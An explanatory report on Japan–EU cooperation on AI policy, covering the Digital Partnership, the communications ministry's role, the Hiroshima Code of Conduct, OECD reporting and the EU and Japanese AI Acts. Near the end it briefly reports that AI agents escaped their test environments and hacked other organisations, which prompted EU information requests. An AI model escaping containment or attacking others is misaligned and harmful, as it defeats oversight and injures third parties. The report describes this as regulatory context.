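# Japan–EU cooperation on AI under the Digital Partnership, and the part of Japan's communications ministry

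## The 2022 agreement and the ministries that carry it out

The Japan–EU Digital Partnership is a non-binding agreement under which Japan and the European Union work together on digital policy, including semiconductors, submarine cables, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Their leaders launched it in Tokyo on 12 May 2022. It was the first of the EU's four digital partnerships; the others are with South Korea, Singapore and Canada. Ministers meet once a year in the Digital Partnership Council and issue a joint statement. They have met four times, most recently in Brussels on 5 May 2026.

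Five of the 83 paragraphs in the partnership's founding text deal specifically with AI. Japan and the EU also work on AI in the G7 group of large democracies and in the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. The best-known AI texts that both Japan and the EU endorse came out of those bodies, so it is hard to tell what the partnership has added. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and online platforms, led the G7's AI talks in 2023. In the partnership, however, it is one of three Japanese participants, alongside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency, the government's digital policy body.

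### From the 2021 summit to the launch

Japanese and EU officials were discussing AI before the Digital Partnership. In the *Japan-EU Summit 2021 Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 27 May 2021), the leaders promised to strengthen digital cooperation and listed "safe and ethical applications of artificial intelligence" alongside cybersecurity, 5G and blockchain. In the annex, they assigned AI to two existing channels, an ICT Policy Dialogue and an ICT Strategy Workshop.

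Accounts differ slightly on when the Digital Partnership was proposed. DIGITALEUROPE's *Industry Recommendations for further EU-Japan Digital Cooperation* (2022) dates the proposal to the May 2021 summit. According to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Seminar* (2025), Ikeda Mitsuru, the Digital Agency's director for the partnership, dated it to September 2021, the month the agency opened. Ikeda's date fits the summit statement better, because the statement does not use the term "Digital Partnership".

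Ikeda also called the industry letter a catalyst. Three associations sent it on 1 March 2022: DIGITALEUROPE, the Japan Business Council in Europe, and the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association. On AI, they wanted Japan and the EU to agree on principles and spread them to other countries. They also wanted the two sides to align their requirements for AI systems closely, whether each chose binding law or softer guidance, and to keep to international standards, an area in which European and Japanese standards bodies were already planning a joint working group.

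The founding text two months later included both principles and standards, but not aligned requirements. The two sides agreed only to understand each other's methods and to explore cooperation on technical requirements. A company selling the same AI system in Osaka and Milan pays for every difference between the two sets of requirements, and its costs do not fall because officials understand those differences.

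Prime Minister Kishida Fumio and the EU's presidents, Charles Michel and Ursula von der Leyen, launched the partnership. In the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement EU-Japan Summit 2022* (2022), they repeated the 2021 phrase about safe and ethical AI, said they wanted "concrete results", and promised to review progress every year.

### What kind of agreement it is

The partnership creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law and has no financial implications for either side, according to paragraph 11 of its founding text, the *Japan-EU Digital Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). Cooperation is voluntary under paragraph 21, and either side can end the arrangement by ceasing to take part.

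Money for joint work therefore has to come from other sources. For example, in *Future Prospects for the Japan-EU Digital Partnership*, Ikeda (2025) lists Japan's Beyond 5G research fund and the EU's Horizon Europe programme as the sources for one 6G research project, with each side running its own call and selection.

The partnership has little administrative structure. The Digital Partnership Council reviews progress once a year and gives political guidance. The Digital Agency and DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, act informally as its secretariat and must report progress to the ministers, but the text does not require them to publish these reports. Between meetings, officials use channels that mostly existed already, such as the Digital Policy Dialogues and the Cybersecurity Dialogue. The drafters wanted to build on these without replacing them or adding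 bureaucracy. That is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether Japanese and European officials who discuss AI are carrying out the partnership or continuing a conversation they would have had anyway.

Csernatoni and Pejsova (2025) argue in *EU-Japan Digital Partnership* that a non-binding agreement succeeds only if the parties turn intentions into visible deliverables. This test is fair but difficult to apply to the AI paragraphs.

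### The AI provisions, one by one

Paragraph 31 sets out the general aims on AI. Paragraphs 57 to 60, in an annex of "initial" joint actions, mostly restate them. The text uses the verbs "intend", "want" and "should".

The two sides intend to cooperate in putting AI principles into practice and in getting other countries to adopt them. They do not name the principles, but in 2022 the obvious candidates were the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. An outsider can count the countries that sign up to a set of principles and look for those principles in EU law or Japanese guidance. It is harder to tell whether the partnership contributed to either result, since both recommendations had their own promoters.

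Paragraph 57 is about Japan and the EU understanding each other's "risk-based approach", which means setting stricter requirements for AI systems that could do more harm. Outsiders cannot check whether officials understand one another. A published comparison of the two approaches would be decent evidence, but the text does not call for one. Four years later, in the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), ministers still acknowledged the importance of better mutual understanding.

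The agreement comes closest to what industry had requested on technical requirements for trustworthy AI, but there the two sides promise only to explore cooperation, which they could do by holding one meeting. They did not promise a shared test method or a common checklist, either of which an outsider could easily inspect.

They also undertook twice, in nearly the same words, to pursue common positions in the G7, the G20, the OECD and UNESCO. This may well be most of the partnership's AI work, but it is the hardest part to observe because the coordination happens privately before meetings. A communiqué signed by every member shows that Japan and the EU agreed with the others, but not whether the two had coordinated beforehand.

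The commitment to practical work in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative launched in 2020, is the easiest to verify, because a project has a title, participants and usually a report. GPAI gained a support centre in Tokyo in July 2024, which Ichikawa (2025) places at NICT, Japan's national communications research institute. However, the centre is not a joint project with the EU, and the AI items of the 2026 joint statement do not mention GPAI.

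Under paragraph 60, the two sides should work towards coordinated positions on AI in international standards organisations, and paragraph 75 lists AI among the fields where they seek common goals from the early stages of research. Finished standards are public, so an outsider can see whether one exists and whether both sides use it, but the negotiating positions behind it are much less visible. It is also hard to attribute the standards bodies' joint working group to the partnership, because they had planned it before the partnership began.

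The drafters were less specific about AI than about other subjects in the same annex. They named the supercomputers to which researchers might get reciprocal access (Fugaku in Japan; LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum in Europe) and proposed common reporting templates for online platforms. Timing probably explains part of the difference. In March 2022 the industry associations were still writing about the "upcoming" EU AI Act, and Japan was governing AI through guidelines.

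### The frameworks that followed

The EU AI Act is a binding law that took effect in August 2024, with duties that apply in phases. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. It sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

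The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's effort on advanced AI. G7 leaders started it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency and half a year after the release of ChatGPT. They asked their ministers to work with the OECD and GPAI, and by December the ministers had a four-part framework: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, a code of conduct and joint projects. The EU took part as a member of the G7, so Csernatoni and Pejsova are mistaken in calling the process EU-initiated.

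The October 2023 Hiroshima Code of Conduct is the voluntary code within that framework for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, Teramura and Iida (2025) describe it as a set of specific actions under each guiding principle, including assessing risks before and after release and publishing what a system can and cannot do. Since February 2025, developers have been able to use an OECD questionnaire to report publicly on how they apply the code.

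### Who does what in Tokyo

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes itself in *Launch of Japan-EU Digital Partnership* (2022) as one of three "main contributors" and names the Digital Agency and DG CONNECT as the coordinators. The Digital Agency's *Launch of the Japan-EU Digital Partnership* describes the same roles and calls the two coordinators "nodal agencies".

It is less clear which ministry handles AI within the partnership. The 2026 joint statement attributes all the AI commitments to "both sides", although it later names MIC and DG CONNECT as the parties to an arrangement on platform regulation, and the Japan Fair Trade Commission as a party to another on competition. Olivier Bringer of DG CONNECT told the October 2025 seminar that the Commission would hold dialogues with MIC and METI in March 2026, so AI matters may go through either ministry or both.

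MIC's part in the Hiroshima AI Process is much better documented. The ministry hosted the G7 ministers' online meeting of 7 September 2023, according to its *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). All three Japanese bodies hosted the concluding meeting on 1 December. MIC's minister, Suzuki Junji, chaired the AI talks there, and the digital minister, Kono Taro, chaired those on cross-border data, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The ministry's interest dates back to a study group on AI research guidelines and a Japanese proposal on AI governance at a G7 ministerial in 2016.

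MIC still runs much of the follow-up to the Hiroshima AI Process. In 2025 its special adviser Iida Yoichi chaired both the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and the Hiroshima Friends Group, which is made up of governments that support the process, most of them outside the G7. The group had 65 members by March 2026, when MIC co-hosted its second in-person meeting with the OECD and the World Bank, as described in MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*. When the Digital Partnership Council promises to win more supporters for the process, MIC is the body in Tokyo most likely to do the work, though it would do most of it even without the partnership.

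The Foreign Ministry has a smaller role. Its parliamentary vice-minister, Shimada Tomoaki, closed the March 2026 meeting, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a civil society group that supports the process.

MIC and METI jointly produce the AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. According to MIC's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries merged two older MIC guidelines, on AI research and on AI use, with a METI guideline on governance, then added the Hiroshima principles and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Each ministry has its own expert panel. MIC's secretariat is an AI policy office in its bureau for international strategy, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026), a paper on the year's activities. The same paper reports an autumn 2025 survey of companies in five industry associations,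 in which 46% of respondents had used the guidelines in their own AI governance. One of the associations is devoted to AI governance, so the figure for Japanese business as a whole is probably lower.

Since 2025 the centre of Japanese AI policy has moved towards the Cabinet Office, which is not among the partnership's three main contributors. Japan's AI Act provides for an AI Strategic Headquarters (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member. Its tasks include drawing up a national AI plan and requesting cooperation from the ministries (Foreign Press Center Japan, 2025). Kiuchi Minoru, then minister for science and technology policy, became the first minister in charge of AI (JST, *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge*, 2025). The cabinet adopted the first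 plan on 23 December 2025, and the July 2026 version has a section on leading AI governance (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026).

Ichikawa sees a structural weakness in this arrangement because the Cabinet Office has the central role, while only MIC and METI have any expertise in AI technology, and theirs is limited. The arrangement also complicates matters for the EU, which has to look beyond its three usual partners to discuss Japan's AI Act with the people in charge of it. The founding text allows this, since the Digital Agency is to involve "all relevant services", and Kiuchi set a precedent by signing a letter of intent on quantum technology with the Commission during the Digital Partnership Council's 2025 meeting.

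Technical work on AI safety belongs to another body, the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced it on 14 February 2024 to examine methods for evaluating AI safety. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under METI and the Digital Agency, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). MIC, the Foreign Ministry and the Cabinet Office are members, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still lists 12 ministries and agencies, plus five related organisations. At the October 2025 seminar, Marco Canton of Fujitsu suggested arrangements between Japan AISI and its EU counterparts. If the 2022 promise on technical requirements ever leads to shared test methods, they will probably come through Japan AISI, where MIC is one of the 12 ministries and agencies.

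## 2023 and 2024: the first two ministerial meetings and the promise of compatible AI rules

The Digital Partnership Council met for the first time in Tokyo on 3 July 2023, fourteen months after the partnership's launch. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, co-chaired it with Digital Minister Kono, MIC's minister Matsumoto Takeaki and METI's state minister Ota Fusae. They had little to report on AI. The joint statement of the Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council (2023) lists six areas in which the two sides had been working to deliver results and three in which they had a "constructive dialogue", but neither list includes AI. Breton and Matsumoto signed a memorandum on submarine cables at the meeting, and the Commission and METI signed one on semiconductors the next day. The two sides signed no memorandum on AI and set out only a paragraph of intentions.

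### A channel for updates

The two sides intended to set up a "permanent communication channel" for regular updates on their laws and other frameworks for trustworthy AI. They also wanted to discuss generative AI, which produces text or images, and foundation models, the large models behind it. They would contribute to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, then six weeks old, and coordinate their approaches in GPAI. In their statement, they also listed generative AI among the areas for "future common actions" but did not name any.

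Officials seem to have used existing channels for the updates. At a video meeting between MIC and DG CONNECT on 20 February 2024, the Japanese side described its draft AI Guidelines for Business and the EU side described the next steps for the EU AI Act, according to MIC's *Outcomes of the 29th Japan-EU ICT Policy Dialogue* (2024). This dialogue is much older than the partnership, and MIC and DG CONNECT discussed AI there again in March 2025 and March 2026. METI holds a separate Digital Policy Dialogue with DG CONNECT. AI was on its agenda in April 2025, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation, and in March 2026, according to CADE's *EU and Japan hold 9th digital policy dialogue to advance cooperation* (2026).

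The two sides did update each other, about once a year in each dialogue. MIC's summaries list what each side "explained" but are too short to show whether either learned anything it could not have read in the other's press releases. Yearly meetings are also slow for AI policy; the G7 published the Hiroshima Code of Conduct between the Tokyo meeting and the February video call. Officials must have talked more often than the summaries show, but it is unclear how often.

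There is less evidence of the promised exchanges on foundation models. In March 2025, Juha Heikkilä, the Commission's adviser on international aspects of AI, was still saying that closer cooperation could improve understanding of such models, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Webinar*.

### Binding rules or softer ones

The ministers promised updates on "legislative and non-legislative frameworks", a phrase that covered both the EU's draft law and Japan's guidance. This wording let them avoid their disagreement over which was better.

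Breton had come to Tokyo partly to promote the EU's approach to regulating AI. On the day of the meeting, he posted a list of its topics that included "Regulation on #AI" (The Decoder, *EU and Japan join forces on AI*, 2023). Reuters reported that the EU and its member states had sent officials to discuss AI rules with at least ten Asian countries (BusinessWorld, *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*). They hoped the AI Act would become a global benchmark, as EU data protection law had. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, wanted EU rules to be "copied, applicable and mirrored" in other countries. Seven people close to the talks described the response as lukewarm.

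The EU's case for binding rules was partly economic. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement of June 2023, Breton argued that a clear legal framework would make Europe attractive to start-ups by giving them legal certainty, and would also keep the EU's 440 million citizens safe.

Japan also had economic reasons to favour softer AI rules than the EU's. The day after the meeting, The Japan Times (2023) reported that an official close to the deliberations expected Japan to settle on an approach closer to the American one by the end of the year. According to the fuller version of the story, iTnews Asia's *Japan leaning toward softer AI rules than EU*, AI could help a shrinking population cope with labour shortages and create demand for the advanced chips that Rapidus, a government-backed company, planned to make.

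Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired the government's AI strategy council, called the EU's rules a "little too strict". He objected especially to the proposal that developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, which he considered "almost impossible" for deep learning. He thought the EU cared more about making large companies take responsibility than about promoting innovation. Japan had few such companies to restrain. Matsuo estimated that even with ten times as many AI training processors, the country would probably still have fewer than OpenAI. He also sat on the board of SoftBank Group, so he was not neutral, but his copyright objection was specific and European officials needed to answer it.

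Breton played the difference down, saying he expected the two sets of rules to end up "probably not too far from each other because we share the same values". Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the Commission, later visited Japan and found "a lot of convergence", according to Verdict. She contrasted the conversation there with one she had just had in China, where the two sides had to explain basic things to each other.

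Shared values did not settle whether the two sides' rules would be compatible. Both wanted developers to assess risks, but a developer that skipped the assessment could be fined under the draft EU law, while under Japanese guidance it would probably suffer only harm to its reputation. Nine days after the Tokyo meeting, the Commission's *EU and Japan boost strategic cooperation* (2023) listed "regulatory dialogue and convergence" among the partnership's main aims, although the ministers had promised only dialogue on AI.

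### How the G7 reached a code of conduct

Japan and the EU could agree on the Hiroshima AI Process without settling that argument. The process grew out of a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, which Kono, Matsumoto and METI's minister Nishimura Yasutoshi chaired, according to the G7 (2023). The ministers saw a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term", VOV World (2023) reported. On 30 October, the G7 leaders announced eleven guiding principles and the voluntary Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Six months is quick for an international text, and it helped that no one had to change a law.

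MIC contributed mainly by running the talks, which gave it influence over the timetable and the drafts. According to ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023), the Commission "contributed to" the development of the principles and the code. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, joined the G7 leaders' statement. Each side's contribution is hard to specify more exactly because G7 members adopt such texts jointly and do not sign individual clauses.

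In *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the Commission described the principles and the code as complementing, at international level, the binding rules that EU legislators were still finalising. The EU therefore gave up nothing by endorsing a voluntary code, and Japan gained an international standard that needed no penalties. The disagreement of July remained in November. The code does not count as a result of the Digital Partnership, because although the ministers had promised in Tokyo to contribute to the G7 talks, both sides would have done so anyway as G7 members.

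### The commitments made in Brussels

The second meeting took place in Brussels on 30 April 2024. Thirteen days earlier, the Commission and the three Japanese bodies had held an online workshop where more than 20 organisations, mostly business associations and academic bodies, presented requests. EU-Japan Digital Partnerships' *Report on the Public-Private Stakeholders Workshop* (2024) records those on AI. DIGITALEUROPE asked the two sides to advance the Hiroshima AI Process. The Japan Business Council in Europe (JBCE) asked for close alignment between the EU AI Office and Japan AISI, and for joint "sandboxes" where companies could try out generative AI systems and see how compatible the two sides' rules and standards are. ADRA, a European association for AI, data and robotics, wanted a trustworthy AI label and an agreement to recognise each other's conformity assessments.

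The Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement* (2024) included the requests about the Hiroshima AI Process and the two AI bodies, but not those about the sandboxes, the label and the recognition agreement. Ministers took up the requests they could meet with further cooperation between officials, and left out those that needed a budget or a legal instrument.

The ministers committed the EU AI Office and Japan AISI to work together under a future "administrative arrangement", a document in which public bodies set out how they will cooperate. They gave no date or list of subjects, and in 2026 the arrangement was still a plan. The two bodies can share ways of testing a model, but only the EU AI Office has a binding law to enforce, so Japan AISI has no supervisory decisions to offer in return for the EU's.

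The ministers also promised to speed up outreach for the Hiroshima AI Process beyond the G7, starting at the OECD's ministerial council two days later. Some of the private coordination, which is usually hard to see, is visible here. At the February video meeting, MIC and DG CONNECT had confirmed that they would cooperate ahead of the same OECD meeting, and MIC had described its efforts to win over more countries and companies. Japan appears to have done most of the work. MIC's *Outcomes of the 30th Japan-EU ICT Policy Dialogue* (2025) records that the Japanese side reported on the new Hiroshima Friends Group in March 2025.

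The ministers also committed to share updated information about which Japanese and EU organisations supported the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and to encourage organisations to commit to it. This was a modest but sensible step in April 2024, when the OECD reporting framework did not yet exist. Each side could have used a list of supporters to decide which organisations to persuade. But the list would not have shown whether supporters followed the code, and the ministers did not promise to publish the list.

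The broadest promise was to keep making the two sides' AI rules more interoperable, with the Hiroshima AI Process as the basis. AI rules are interoperable to the degree that work done to meet one set also counts toward another, even if the sets are not identical. The idea came from the G7. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes interoperability as a key objective of the Hiroshima AI Process and quotes a pledge that G7 leaders made in Italy later in 2024 to enhance it, "while recognizing that approaches and policy instruments may vary".

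The ministers probably chose the word "interoperability" deliberately. In the same joint statement, they promised to work on "convergence between their regulatory approaches" to data flows, a field in which the EU already recognised Japan's privacy protection as adequate, but they made no such promise for AI. Interoperability also suited a time when nobody knew what Japan's AI rules would be. In early 2024 the country seemed to be heading for much broader AI legislation, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, but the government later chose a lighter approach, as the title indicates.

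### The AI Pact and the AI Guidelines for Business

As a "first step towards interoperability", the two sides would share information on their AI governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Pact and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

The AI Pact is a Commission scheme under which companies voluntarily comply with key provisions of the EU AI Act before they have to. Breton was already planning to discuss it with the heads of Meta and OpenAI in June 2023. The scheme makes sense because the Act's duties apply in stages over about three years, giving companies time to prepare and the Commission time to learn what they struggle with. Companies that signed up later in 2024 pledged at least to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and improve their staff's knowledge of AI.

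MIC and METI published the first version of the AI Guidelines for Business in the same month as the Brussels meeting. It contains ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, followed by separate advice for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Companies decide for themselves how much to do, in proportion to the risk. The ministries also included the Hiroshima principles and code, so a developer that follows the Guidelines closely does much of what the G7 asks.

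The Pact and the Guidelines are both voluntary. Companies join the Pact to prepare for a law that will bind them anyway, but the Guidelines carry no penalty for companies that ignore them, this year or later.

An exchange of information could still have been useful. If officials found that both documents call for a risk assessment, they could work out whether one assessment would serve for both and publish the answer, which would save some work for companies with customers in both markets. The exchange alone would not save this work, though, and the ministers did not promise the later steps. It also could not change anyone's legal duties, so a Japanese company that fully followed the Guidelines would still have to meet the EU AI Act in full when selling in Europe. The Pact was also an odd choice for a long-term comparison because it loses its purpose as the Act's duties begin to apply.

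At the April workshop, Heikkilä suggested that Japanese companies' participation in the Pact could, in the longer term, help the two sides work towards mutual recognition of conformity assessment. Under such an agreement, the EU would accept a Japanese body's assessment of an AI system, and Japan would accept an EU body's. This would cut costs far more than an exchange of documents, but it requires both sides to have assessments to recognise, and Japan had no compulsory conformity assessment for AI. A narrower agreement, in which Japanese bodies test against EU requirements, would be possible without one. It would help Japanese exporters, but Japan would be helping to apply the EU's rules while getting little recognition for its own.

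The two sides later described this first step differently. In its account, which the EU-Japan Centre republished as *EU and Japan advance joint work on digital identity, semiconductors, artificial intelligence*, the Commission said the EU had encouraged Japanese companies to join the Pact, but it did not mention the Guidelines. MIC's *Results of the Ministerial Meeting of the Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council* (2024) mentions neither document, although it keeps the general promise of interoperability. The Commission seems to have seen a chance to recruit companies to comply early with its law, while MIC apparently did not think the exchange worth reporting.

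Some of the exchange took place at the March 2025 dialogue, where the Japanese side explained the Guidelines and the EU side explained the code of practice it was drafting for the AI Act. MIC's summary of the dialogue does not mention the Pact. By March 2026 the officials were discussing the EU AI Act and Japan's AI Act, and MIC's *Outcomes of the Japan-EU ICT Roundtable* (2026) mentions neither the Guidelines nor the Pact.

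Companies could follow some of this at the EU-Japan Centre's public webinar on 19 March 2025. Heikkilä presented the EU AI Act, and Tsuda Makiko of the Cabinet Office presented the bill that became Japan's AI Act, stressing that it contained no regulations or penalties. Marco Canton, speaking for JBCE, asked for more discussion of common standards and repeated the request for a joint sandbox, this time proposing that companies test AI systems from a different industry each year.

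## What the European and Japanese AI rules require, and where they fit together

In March 2025, when Canton repeated JBCE's request, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct was more than a year old and the OECD reporting framework had just opened. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would take effect in less than five months, and Japan's parliament would pass its own AI Act in May. These texts overlap a good deal on what developers should do but hardly at all on the consequences of ignoring them.

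### The eleven actions of the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions. Under actions 1 and 2, developers should find, test for and reduce risks before release, and watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse afterwards. Under actions 3 to 5, they should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt and disclose policies for managing risk. Action 6 covers security, including protection against insiders, and action 7 covers watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. Actions 8 and 9 prioritize safety research and uses of AI in fields such as climate, health and education. Action 10 covers technical standards, and action 11 covers data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

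Action 1 contains most of the detail. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Developers should test for these at several points, in secure environments, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 only encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyright.

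The G7 asked organisations to follow these actions while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches.

### The OECD questionnaire and who has answered it

The original 2025 version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to particular actions in the code. The questions cover, for example, how an organisation classifies risks, whether it uses independent experts to assess them, how it protects copyright, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Nearly all are open questions, so two companies can answer truthfully at very different levels of detail. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noted wide variance among the first 20 reports the OECD analysed and attributed it partly to the unstructured form.

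Companies attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not check the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate answers, acting contrary to its report, or going more than a year without a new report.

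A second version followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. By 30 November, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, since 16 had reported in both years. Eleven of the organisations were Japanese.

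The total is a poor measure of how many developers of advanced models take part. The organisations that have reported include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, pledged in May but had not published a report by the end of November. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had pledged to use the new version, but had not published a second report by then either.

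The OECD reporting framework came more from the G7 than from the Digital Partnership, although Ikeda included it among the "specific actions" emerging from the partnership at the October 2025 seminar, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation. A G7 working group under Italy's presidency asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code, and the OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In *Reporting Framework*, MIC itself calls the result "a direct outcome of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process".

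Ikeda acknowledged in the same sentence that the framework stemmed from the Hiroshima AI Process, so he may have meant only that Japan and the EU both promote it. The partnership most plausibly helped with recruitment, since its ministers promised in 2024 to encourage organisations to commit to the code. But the G7 seems to have had more influence on recruitment too. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none in 2025 to ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version.

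### Japan's AI Act

Japan's AI Act applies to research bodies and to companies that develop, provide or use AI. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI measures. The government must draw up guidelines in line with international norms, and it can study cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give the companies involved guidance and advice, but it cannot fine them under the Act.

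Japan's Act contains no specific duty to test a model, report an incident or publish a document. The AI Guidelines for Business provide that kind of detail. They overlap with the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, so a developer that follows the code, or complies with the EU AI Act, probably does most of what the Japanese government asks of it. Interoperability is therefore mainly a problem for companies going from Japan to Europe.

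### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the EU's model rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Commission is reviewing this higher threshold.

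All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining;
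- publish a summary of the training content, using the EU AI Office's template.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

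The EU Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary but, unlike signing up to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, has legal consequences. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

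Even signatories do not get a "presumption of conformity", which would require the authorities to start by assuming that a company complies. A company gets that presumption only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request, and only for the duties the standard covers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks are not enough.

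The first known test of the Act began in October, when the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from their test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, although the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing.

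The OECD had published new reports from both companies on 2 October, the same month as the Commission's requests. It can respond to such reports only by asking for further information or taking a company off its list.

Legislators also changed the Act in July 2026, but mostly for other kinds of AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material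 or intimate images of people without their consent.

The amendments thus gave a Japanese company selling recruitment software in Europe 16 more months to comply, but no extra time to one offering a new general-purpose model. General-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a deadline the European Commission was already applying before the amendments.

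### The rules side by side

| | Hiroshima Code of Conduct and OECD reporting framework | Japan's AI Act | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most advanced AI; other developers and deployers can also report | Research bodies and companies that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk |
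| Risk assessment | Throughout the system's life | No specific duty | Systemic risks at EU level* |
| Testing | Internal and independent external tests | No specific duty | Documented tests for all, unless open-source; adversarial testing* |
| Incident reporting | Sharing with other developers, authorities and the public, "as appropriate" | No specific duty; the government can study cases of harm | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office* |
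| Security | Cyber and physical security, insider threats | No specific duty | Adequate protection of model and infrastructure* |
| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities, limits and test results | No specific duty | Technical documentation; public summary of training content |
| Copyright | "Appropriate safeguards" | No specific duty; copyright law applies separately | A policy to comply with EU law, including opt-outs |
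| Who checks | The OECD, for completeness only | The government, through studies and advice | The Commission, through the EU AI Office |
| What follows a breach | Possible removal from the OECD's list | Guidance or advice | Orders, fines or withdrawal from the market |

\* Only for models with systemic risk.

### An illustration: a Japanese model in the EU

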